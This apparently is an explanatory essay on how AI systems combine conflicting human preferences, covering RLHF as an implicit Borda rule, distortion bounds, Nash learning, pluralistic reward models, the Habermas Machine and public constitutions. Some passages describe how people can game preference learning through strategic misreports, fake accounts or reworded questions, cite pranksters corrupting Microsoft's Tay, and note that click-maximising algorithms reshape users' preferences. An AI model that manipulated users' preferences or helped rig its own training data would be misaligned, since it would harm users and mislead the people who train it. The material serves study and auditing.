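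Suppose the robot watches how the residents set the thermostat and copies the average. Cleo now turns it up to 28 degrees instead of just claiming to want 28. In general, someone who wants the average of N settings to be t can get it by choosing N × t minus the sum of the others' settings. Fickinger and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the best misleading behaviour for a common family of learning methods. It ran quickly in a small simulated world, so the difficulty of the calculation is unlikely to keep people honest.

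Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. If Cleo has to live at 28 degrees while the robot learns, lying makes her less comfortable. They call such learning *collegial*, and prove that honesty is always best once people care enough about the direct results of their behaviour. In a model election with three voters and three options, strategic voting could be worthwhile for a third of possible preferences when votes had no direct results. The share fell to a ninth when voters cared about the direct results as much as about the outcome. As Fickinger and colleagues note in an earlier paper, these direct results matter less the more often the robot will act afterwards, so Cleo may accept a week at 28 degrees to get years at 22.

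Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of what can happen when people can lie without consequences. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught it to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. They may be right, but people also hide honest opinions from their employers, so the threat of consequences can also make a machine learn the wrong preferences.

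### Changing who is asked and what they want

Strategyproofness takes the group of people and their real preferences as given, so it does not protect against someone who changes either. In the example with weights of −2, −1 and 1, the third annotator could open two more accounts, each with a weight of 1. The median would then be 1, and the model would become wordy.

The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" only for strategic misreporting. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) uses it for any action that shifts the combined result in the direction the actor wants. The actor might change whose values count, how the system measures them, or how it combines them.

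Designers can do all of this openly. They can hold the residents' meeting on a floor Ada can't reach, or ask "Should one resident get the whole fund?" instead of "Should everyone be able to reach their own flat?" Baum points out that designers often have several defensible options, so they can work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on principle.

Outsiders can spread disinformation, or keep opponents from voting by telling them the wrong day. If AI systems had standing, someone could create voters by copying software. In Baum's most extreme case, a powerful AI follows the values of everyone alive, and a state kills its opponents to change the values the AI follows. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* warns that AI systems might change people's preferences, and argues that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to make their users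 more predictable.

Changing people's values isn't always wrong, since teachers and honest campaigners do it too. Baum suggests judging an attempt by whether society's existing decision process, such as its laws, supports it, whether it improves how the system counts people and their values, and whether it is right by some independent ethical standard. The independent standard is necessary because a system that counts only living people doesn't by itself rule out killing some of them, and a dictatorship's laws might allow it. Baum therefore considers limiting which decisions may rest on the combined values. The residents' agent could, for example, refuse any plan that stops someone from reaching their home, however many votes it gets.

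### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor can first test the rule by replacing each person's report in turn with more extreme ones, to see whether that person would gain and how much the others would lose. Several signs in the data and the records then deserve a closer look:

- Reports move to the ends of the scale after people learn how the rule works.
- Someone's reports don't match their behaviour when nothing depends on it.
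- An annotator shows a strong taste in one task that is absent from similar tasks.
- Many new accounts give nearly identical answers shortly before a decision.
- One group's participation drops suddenly.
- The result changes when the auditor rewords the question or draws a new sample.
- The designers chose the sample, the wording or the weights after seeing some of the answers.

None of these signs proves that anyone lied. Ada's honest reports and Ben's false ones both run from 0 to 100, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside the reports, such as how each resident gets up the stairs.

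## How language models trained on human feedback combine conflicting judgments

If the residents' agent is a language model, its training combined many people's judgments before Ada, Ben and Cleo reported anything. Developers who use RLHF usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise around one correct judgment, but when annotators want different things, RLHF combines their preferences using an implicit rule.

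### From comparisons to one score

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer x a score r(x). To fit the scores to annotators' comparisons, the developer assumes that annotators choose as the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952:

probability of preferring x to y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this shortcut leads to the same result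 in their setting.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what this procedure does when annotators disagree. To isolate the aggregation, they assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. The fit then minimises

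− the sum over all pairs of P(x, y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y))

1. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(x) makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer x: the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all answers y equals the average of P(x, y) over all answers y.
2. The right-hand side is how often x beats a randomly drawn answer, which is its Borda score.
3. The left-hand side rises with r(x), and it is the same function for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

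The equation in step 1 comes from a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot for the best way up to a castle, and the possible answers are the steps, the tram and a taxi. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the steps first, then the tram, then the taxi. The other 40% find steps difficult and rank the tram first, then the taxi, then the steps.

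| Answer | Preferred to steps | Preferred to tram | Preferred to taxi | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Tram | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Taxi | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The tram gets the highest reward although only 40% of annotators prefer it to the steps. The reward model predicts that 58% would. One score per answer can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fit matches each answer's average instead. For the tram, the model predicts 58% against the steps and 82% against the taxi, which average 70%, the same as the annotators' actual average.

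Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with strong but narrower support. Critics say this makes models bland. Here the rule helps the minority, but only as long as the minority is large enough. If people who find steps difficult made up 30% of the annotators, the steps would win by 70% to 65%. The percentages would be the same if those people could not use the steps at all.

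The next stage of training can make the model give an answer with only a small lead almost every time. In the simplest version, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The developer chooses k, which sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. If the three answers start out equally likely and k is 1, the model recommends the tram 51% of the time and the steps 38%. If k is 10, it recommends the tram 95% of the time. Researchers call this narrowing *preference collapse*.

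Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The model then follows a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the steps now get the highest reward because they beat both alternatives, and the 40% no longer affect the result. Keeping only the majority's choice can therefore determine which answer the model gives, even though it looks like data cleaning. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority labels can under-represent some social groups.

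### Near-copies of an answer

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers the annotators see, as with the three worse lifts in the building. Language models write those answers and tend to repeat the same few ideas in different wordings. Suppose the castle data contain four wordings of the tram answer, and annotators are evenly split between any two of them. Each wording still wins 40% of its comparisons with the steps and all of those with the taxi, but only half of those with the other three wordings, so its average falls to 58%. Repeating the tram answer has therefore given the highest reward to the steps, which still win 60%.

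Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Four paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer, and the tram leads again.

The remedy requires somebody to choose a measure of how similar two answers are. If one of two otherwise similar answers adds that the tram has a ramp, most visitors would call it a copy of the other, but a wheelchair user might call it a different answer.

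### Ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score every answer separately. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate scores from features that answers share. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can make them violate even the Pareto condition.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the original counterexample, which we can restate with two features, detail and warmth. Two-thirds of the annotators like both equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth. They compare three answers:

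| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Score for the two-thirds | Score for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The larger group ranks X, Y, Z and the smaller group ranks Z, Y, X. The Borda scores are 67%, 50% and 33%, so the fitted reward has to fall by the same amount from X to Y as from Y to Z. X and Y differ only by one point of detail. Y and Z differ by one point of detail and also in warmth, but the difference in detail accounts for the whole fall. The fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.47 and warmth a weight of 0, although most annotators like warmth and nobody dislikes it.

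Suppose a new answer has a detail of 0.9 and a warmth of 1.2. Both groups prefer it to Z, because it scores 2.1 instead of 2 for the larger group and −0.9 instead of −1 for the smaller one. But the reward model gives it 0.42 and gives Z 0.47, so training would push the language model towards Z.

In this version the annotators never compared the new answer with Z, but Ge and colleagues proved that the failure can occur even when the data include every annotator's judgment of every pair. Disagreement keeps the fitted weights small. This limited weight goes to the kinds of comparison that are most common or involve the largest differences, and a unanimous judgment about a small difference may get none.

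Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible isn't enough to prevent this failure. It can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks, including the transformers that language models use.

Another approach is to change the data instead of the model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the annotators don't all have identical tastes. The reward then always respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and all the differences have the same size. Covering all directions equally is not enough if the sizes vary. No real data set meets these conditions exactly, but a developer can come closer by rescaling the differences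 and giving more weight to rare kinds of comparison.

Even with ideal data, the reward does not always match the majority's preference. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it always should, because if people were split into two camps, the model would have to switch completely from one camp's wishes to the other's as support passed 50%.

The unanimity failure may matter most when written principles replace annotators. Thousands of annotators rarely all prefer the same answer, but a constitution might contain only a few principles, and one answer can easily do better on all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. Their result then means that an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

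### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose the reward model has none of these faults. The comparisons may still not contain the information needed to maximise total utility. To measure the problem, Gölz and colleagues give each person their own utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that

probability that a person prefers x to y = σ(β × (U(x) − U(y)))

The *precision* β describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. If an answer is better for someone by 0.1, they choose it 52% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 10, and 99% when β is 50.

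In a group of 1,000 people with a precision of 10, about 48 get 1 point from a special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 952 get nothing from the special answer and 0.01 points from each of the others. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the 48 nearly always choose the special answer, while the 952 choose the ordinary one slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, and every pair of answers splits 50:50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Yet the special answer is worth an average of 0.048 points per person, and each ordinary answer is worth less than 0.01.

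The information disappears because choices respond less and less as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.01 moves someone's choice probability 2.5 percentage points away from an even split. A preference of 1 is a hundred times stronger but moves it 50 points, only 20 times as far, so the comparisons undercount the strong preference by a factor of five. The data would look the same whichever answer was the special one. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can do much better than guessing, which will usually produce about a fifth of the possible utility.

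### How much each method can lose

*Distortion* is the best achievable total utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, this is about β/2. Standard RLHF does worse. If there is no limit on how far the model may move from the original, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the formula above.

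| Precision β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF, without a limit on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable. When annotators' choices vary, how often they choose each option gives information about how much they care. That information is lost when they always choose what they prefer, because weak and strong preferences then produce the same choices, as they do on a ballot.

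In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model from the original, and the upper limit in the table then no longer holds. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which nearly all the comparisons set answer A or B against answer C, which the original model hardly ever writes. Most people love C, get a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. If the minority is the right size, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. The model can't move far enough to write C often, so it chooses between A and B and picks B, which almost nobody wants. In examples of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with β. If the developer also pairs answers in a correlated way, the loss has no upper limit.

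These examples rely on a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers the model can give. The paper leaves open how bad RLHF can get without such a mismatch. The same concern applies to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which fitted one Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. LMArena deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often, so Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

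All of these are worst cases. They show that a particular chatbot's comparison data can't rule out that it gives its users a fifth of what it could, but they don't show that it does.

### Nash learning, step by step

Rémi Munos and colleagues developed an alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, which avoids giving each answer a single score. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, rather than the Nash product.

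1. The developer trains a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of people would prefer the first. These predictions may form a cycle, which scores never can.
2. Two versions of the language model each answer the same prompt. A version's payoff is the predicted share of people who prefer its answer.
3. Training looks for a version that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself and adjusts.
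4. Both players pay a penalty for moving away from the original model.

No other permitted version beats the final one more than half the time on average. Without the penalty, the result is the maximal lottery over possible answers.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in the table, whichever pairs the annotators compare and however tightly the developer limits the model's movement. The version with the highest total utility is one of the possible opponents, so Nash learning's version wins at least half of its comparisons with it. Those comparisons undercount strong preferences by at most a factor of about β/2, so the loss in utility can't be larger than that. Borda scores compare two answers by how each does against other answers, so the same undercounting can enter twice, which is why the factor is squared in their case.

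Nash learning has a better guarantee than standard RLHF, but it doesn't always give a better result. In the castle example, suppose the 60% get 1 point from the steps and 0.9 from the tram, while the 40% get nothing from the steps and 1 from the tram. The tram's average is 0.94 and the steps' is 0.60. With a precision of 10, the majority sometimes choose the tram because their preference for the steps is slight, so the tram wins by 56% to 44% and Nash learning picks it. With a precision of 50, the steps win by 60% to 40% and Nash learning always recommends them, while standard RLHF still favours the tram. Nash learning also solves only part of the problem with copies. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the other answers, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can affect them, however close they are.

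The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results with the ratings of people left out of training. For each of six overlapping groups, such as parents or people who work from home, they divided the average rating under the best single policy for that group by the group's average under the method being tested. The worst-served group's ratio was 1.28 under Nash learning, but only 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but made several groups worse off. A method that could serve different groups differently reduced the ratio to 1.08.

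### Why a second comparison helps

Suppose half of the annotators strongly prefer formal answers and half strongly prefer casual ones. If each annotator makes one comparison, formal answers win 50% of the time, just as they would if nobody cared about formality. Having each annotator compare two different pairs distinguishes these cases, because almost everyone in the divided population chooses the same style twice, while annotators who don't care about formality do so about half the time.

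The same test works on the 1,000 people with a special answer. If each person compares it with two different ordinary answers, and only their tastes link the two choices, about 26.2% choose it both times, compared with 25% if nobody cared. This small gap distinguishes two populations that look identical in single comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of preferences in a population and how common each is. A developer can then maximise whatever combination of utilities seems fair, including the Nash product. With only one comparison per annotator, even a fair-minded developer couldn't tell a mildly acceptable answer from one that half the population loves and half hates. Asking each person to choose the best of three answers can provide similar information to two comparisons.

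The extra comparisons help only if the developer records who made them and analyzes each person's choices together. Standard RLHF and Nash learning both pool the data, and Gölz and colleagues prove that neither method's worst-case guarantee improves, however many comparisons each person makes.

### Training as sampling an annotator

The Borda result describes which answer ranks first. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a second description of the hidden rule, based on how much each person gains from the model. They assume that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores predict, and that the questions it receives in use resemble those in training. Each person's expected benefit is then exactly the same as if the developer picked an annotator at random for each question and followed that annotator's choice.

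The castle example shows how this fits with the Borda scores. The fitted model chooses the steps over the tram 42% of the time, while a randomly picked annotator would do so 60% of the time. But the model chooses the steps over the taxi 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the annotator. These differences cancel out, so the steps win equally often across all the pairs whether the model or a random annotator chooses.

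An annotator's influence depends on how many labels they supply. The model in effect picks an annotator at random and gives that person's answer, so someone who provides 5% of the labels on every question is picked 5% of the time. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, this is a random dictatorship. But when they sometimes choose an answer they like less, each of them can gain by answering as though their preferences were stronger than they are.

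Wojtowicz and colleagues studied who gains and who loses using Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 judgments of chatbot answers by people in five countries. They described the answers with 15 features and estimated preferences separately for each of the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses. A person counts as harmed if the model serves them worse than choosing between the two answers at random. When choices were highly precise, the utilitarian sum, RLHF and a random dictatorship each harmed some annotators. The sum harms people whose preferences conflict with the weighted total, and the other two methods harm people who would disagree with most of the annotators picked in their place.

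This harm disappears if each person is guaranteed at least the benefit they would get from random choice. This floor is equivalent to giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise have been harmed. It lowers the average benefit, and a higher floor lowers it further. Most of this loss comes from a small number of annotators with unusual preferences, and removing one of them from the data would benefit everyone else. A developer who looks only at the average would therefore have a reason to remove the people the floor protects.

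Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much less total benefit a random dictatorship produces than the utilitarian sum in four kinds of decision. For each kind, they calculated the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. The third column converts this gap into a typical split.

| Decision | Total benefit lost | Typical split |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 83 to 17 |
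| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% | 80 to 20 |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 76 to 24 |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 70 to 30 |

Following one person at random loses less when people agree more. The food data came from only 19 people, so that row is the least certain. The random dictatorship had a lower total, but when choices were precise it spread benefits most evenly between people, with RLHF a distant second.

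The exact identity depends on each person's utility being a weighted sum of the chosen features. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, predictions clearly improved only for the kidney decisions. Ignoring the squares reduced the total benefit by 1.1% there and by at most 4.0% elsewhere. A larger uncertainty is how well anyone can estimate a single annotator's preferences from a few dozen comparisons. For the chatbot answers, the estimates correctly predicted about three-quarters of each person's other choices, which is enough to believe that some people are harmed but too inaccurate to identify them with certainty.

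### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor who has the comparison data can run the first five of these checks without retraining the language model. The last two need new answers from people.

1. **Count the labels.** Work out what share of the labels each annotator and each group supplied, because these shares act as weights. If the developer merged labels by majority, refit the reward model to the unmerged ones and see which answers change places.
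2. **Compare predicted and actual choices.** For pairs that many annotators judged, set the reward model's prediction beside the real percentages. A gap like the castle example's 58% against 40% shows where one score per answer misrepresents what people want.
3. **Add paraphrases.** Put several rewordings of one answer into the data, refit, and check whether the order of the other answers changes.
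4. **Test unanimous pairs.** Collect pairs in which every annotator preferred the same answer, or in which one answer is better on every written principle, and count how often the reward model reverses them. If it does, look at the differences between the compared answers. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, to see whether a few kinds of difference dominate.
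5. **Compare the answers people judged with the answers the model writes.** If the finished model mostly produces kinds of answer that annotators rarely saw, its rewards for them may be badly wrong.
6. **Ask some annotators for more comparisons.** Give them at least two related pairs and keep the results linked to the person. If people's choices are much more consistent than the pooled percentages suggest, the pool is hiding a real division.
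7. **Measure the result for each group.** Have people who took no part in the training rate the finished model's answers. For each group, compare the average rating with what the best single policy for that group would have achieved, as Brodkey and colleagues did with coffee. This has to use ratings or some other evidence of how much people care, since more comparisons of the original kind would repeat the original blind spot.

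## When not to merge preferences into one

The castle chatbot had to choose between the steps and the tram only because it gave every visitor the same answer. If it first asked each visitor whether they could manage steps, it would not need to weigh the 60% against the 40%. Many disagreements between an AI system's users can likewise be avoided by giving them different answers. Some critics go further and argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy combined preferences even when people have to share the result.

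### The case for agreed norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues against merging everyone's preferences into one. It proposes instead that each AI system follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would follow standards of good assistance. The assistant would still learn what its own user wants, but the norms would stop it from harming others.

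One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to adding up preferences is that people's answers may not be about what matters. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total measures enjoyment and leaves out the writers' claim to their work. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgments about harmful content, they would often give more weight to the people it could harm, who tend to know more about its effects. If most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, a model trained on equally weighted judgments will overlook it too.

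They also worry about who would control a single system that optimised the preferences of all humanity. Such a system would need an impossible amount of information, and whoever controlled it could impose their own values on everyone else. No developer with a realistic chance of building one has an incentive to make it impartial. Agreeing on norms requires less goodwill, because self-interested parties can accept rules that benefit all of them.

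Rankings also leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a community that disagrees about free speech. One side values open debate because it helps people find the truth, while the other wants limits because harmful speech threatens dignity and safety. A table of preferences shows two opposite rankings, as if they were merely different tastes. In a discussion, each side could respond to the other's reasons.

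Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that familiar goals, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that these goals fail to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. Where people disagree about values, they argue, the justification should come from principles produced by a fair process. This builds on Gabriel's proposal in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, instead of the true moral theory. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the idea to the competing claims of an assistant, its user, its developer and society.

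### What agreement leaves undecided

A defender of aggregation can accept much of this and still ask how the norms would apply to the building fund. The money would go to the lift under "make the building accessible first" and to the garden under "let the majority decide". Either norm settles the trade-off between Ada and her neighbours, just as a set of weights would. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the constitutions that AI companies write, which they describe as products of aggregation.

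Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms that nobody could reasonably reject, a test they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. One way to apply it is to compare individual complaints without adding them up. Suppose a resident's complaint against a project is the number of points they lose compared with their favourite. The strongest complaint against the lift is Ben's, at 50. Ada has the strongest complaint against insulation, at 55, and against the garden, at 100. The lift wins narrowly because its strongest complaint is the smallest. It would still win if the building had three residents like Cleo instead of one, although the garden would then have the highest total. This method avoids adding up points, but it still requires comparing them between people, in this case Ben's 50 with Ada's 55.

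AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* proposes giving randomness a role, drawing on John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This would also require someone to measure the claims first. If the residents' claims were 100 for the lift and 60 for each of the other two projects, a weighted lottery would give the lift about a 45% chance.

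Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance doesn't avoid the problem either, because Rawls and Harsanyi both reasoned this way and reached different rules. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* does point out that the public can evaluate a principle more easily than a huge data set of individual choices.

When people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could follow the norms people would have agreed on. Working out those norms requires a model of bargaining, such as the Nash product, which reintroduces an aggregation rule. They also suggest that each party can run its own system if it has little effect on outsiders. If the effects on others are serious, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They expect people to agree on norms more readily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible,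 since neighbours who would never agree on how many points a lift is worth might agree that everyone should be able to reach their own flat.

If the residents can't agree on how to spend a shared fund, however, the money stays in the bank and Ada has no lift, so deadlock favours whoever is content with the building as it is. Someone has to weigh the residents' interests under either approach. The critics have a stronger case about who should do the weighing, because Ada has more reason to accept a rule she helped to write than weights a designer chose for her.

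### Personal settings

If a choice affects only one person, that person can make it. With a thermostat in each flat, Ada, Ben and Cleo can each have the temperature they want instead of the median, and nobody gains by lying about their preference. A chatbot can likewise let each user choose the length or tone of its replies.

Few users provide enough data to train a separate model for each. As Halpern and colleagues explain, developers instead describe each user's tastes with a few numbers, such as the weights on several common reward components. They estimate these numbers from a handful of the user's choices and use them to adapt a shared model. In the coffee experiment, the worst-served group did best when different groups could get different coffees, which gives some idea of the possible benefit of personalization.

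Coffee is an easy case because each person can have their own. But when one person's choices affect others, a system that adapts only to that person can disadvantage them, as Harriet's robot would by jumping queues for her. Thermostat settings can affect other residents too, if heat passes through the walls or the residents share a bill. Personalisation can also harm the user by narrowing the information they see and reinforcing what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit it.

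### Sets of models and several answers

A developer can also keep the disagreement in the training data instead of reducing it to one score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers x and y,

total weight of the models that prefer x to y = share of annotators who prefer x to y

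Two models are enough to reproduce all three of the annotators' percentages for the castle. One has the majority's ranking and a weight of 0.6, and the other has the minority's ranking and a weight of 0.4.

The developer doesn't need to know who the annotators are or sort them into groups. The method works as follows:

1. Fit one reward model to the share of annotators who preferred each answer, not just to the majority's choice.
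2. Find where the set's predictions differ from the real shares, and fit another model to those errors.
3. Readjust all the weights, then return to step 2 until new models stop helping.

The paper proves that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, so a small set can be accurate. It also reports tests on four data sets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human annotators. Sets of two to four models often had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that always sides with the majority could achieve. The improvement tapered off after about six models.

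However, that is a weak baseline. If annotators split 60 to 40, a model that is scored as siding entirely with the majority has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict close to 60%, but the test did not compare the sets with such predictions. The researchers measured how well the sets matched annotators' votes and how much the models in a set differed, but they did not measure whether users were better off.

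The developer can then train a language model on each reward model. Halpern and colleagues suggest using the language model that best fits a user's stated preference, or picking one at random according to the weights. Random choice would send a visitor who can't climb steps to the steps 60% of the time. They recommend random choice especially for creative work, where variety is useful in itself.

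A third option is to show several answers side by side. For the castle, the visitor would see both the steps and the tram and could choose. This suits advice and brainstorming, but it gives the user more to read, and someone still has to decide which answers to include. It also doesn't help with a shared action, since the residents' agent can describe both the lift and the garden but can build only one.

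Pairwise comparisons may not even show which answers belong on the list. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair of routes. Half might rank the steps first, then the tram, then the taxi, and the other half the reverse. Or half might rank the tram first, then the steps, then the taxi, and the other half the reverse. Both cases produce the same percentages, but the tram is nobody's favourite in the first and the steps are nobody's favourite in the second. A perfectly calibrated set could therefore present an answer as a favourite when nobody ranks it first. To avoid this, the developer would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick the best one.

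Some models in a set may represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the annotators, with a limited loss of accuracy. Their measure averages disagreement over all prompts, so the developer would probably keep a model that represents wheelchair users if they differ from other people only about stairs. The developer might still remove a model that represents a small group with unusual views on most subjects, so the question of whose preferences count remains.

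### The Habermas Machine

People can also change their minds, or find something they all accept, before anyone counts votes. Google DeepMind built a system to help them do this and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

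1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to select statements. The members then rank the selected statements themselves.
4. Each member privately criticises the winning statement, and the system uses the criticisms to write and select revised versions.

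To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

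Groups also became less divided. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such movement, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the change. An exploratory analysis found similar movement when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the process matters more than whether an AI or a person writes the statement.

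Minorities had some influence on the text. They made up 29% of a group on average, and the researchers estimated from the wording that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority did in 20% to 26%.

The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions in three weekly online sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can produce a misinformed statement. The participants also had no power over the policies they discussed, whereas neighbours with money at stake might bargain harder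 or misstate their views.

The Habermas Machine still combines people's preferences about the wording of a statement, but it leaves the policy decision to them. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the simulated election in step 3 contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. The machine uses only rankings, while the earlier version by Bakker and colleagues used predicted strengths of preference. The essay also warns that the model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, which would be like giving some voters a confusing ballot.

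*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the relationships between people taking part in democracy. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who talk privately with a machine may miss some of the benefits of meeting in person. That loss matters more to three people who share a staircase than to strangers discussing Brexit.

### Public input into a model's rules

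Companies can also ask the public to help write a model's rules. In a project described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own at the time. They trained one model on each document. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social characteristics, including disability, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

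This is evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But the organisers selected proposals with support across the camps of voters. A proposal that one camp liked and another disliked was unlikely to be included, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the most divisive questions.

When OpenAI collected views worldwide in 2025, it looked for places where participants disagreed with its existing Model Spec. It adopted some of the resulting proposals and declined others. A revised document is weaker evidence than a test of the finished model. In both projects, the company running the project decided what to do with the public's answers.

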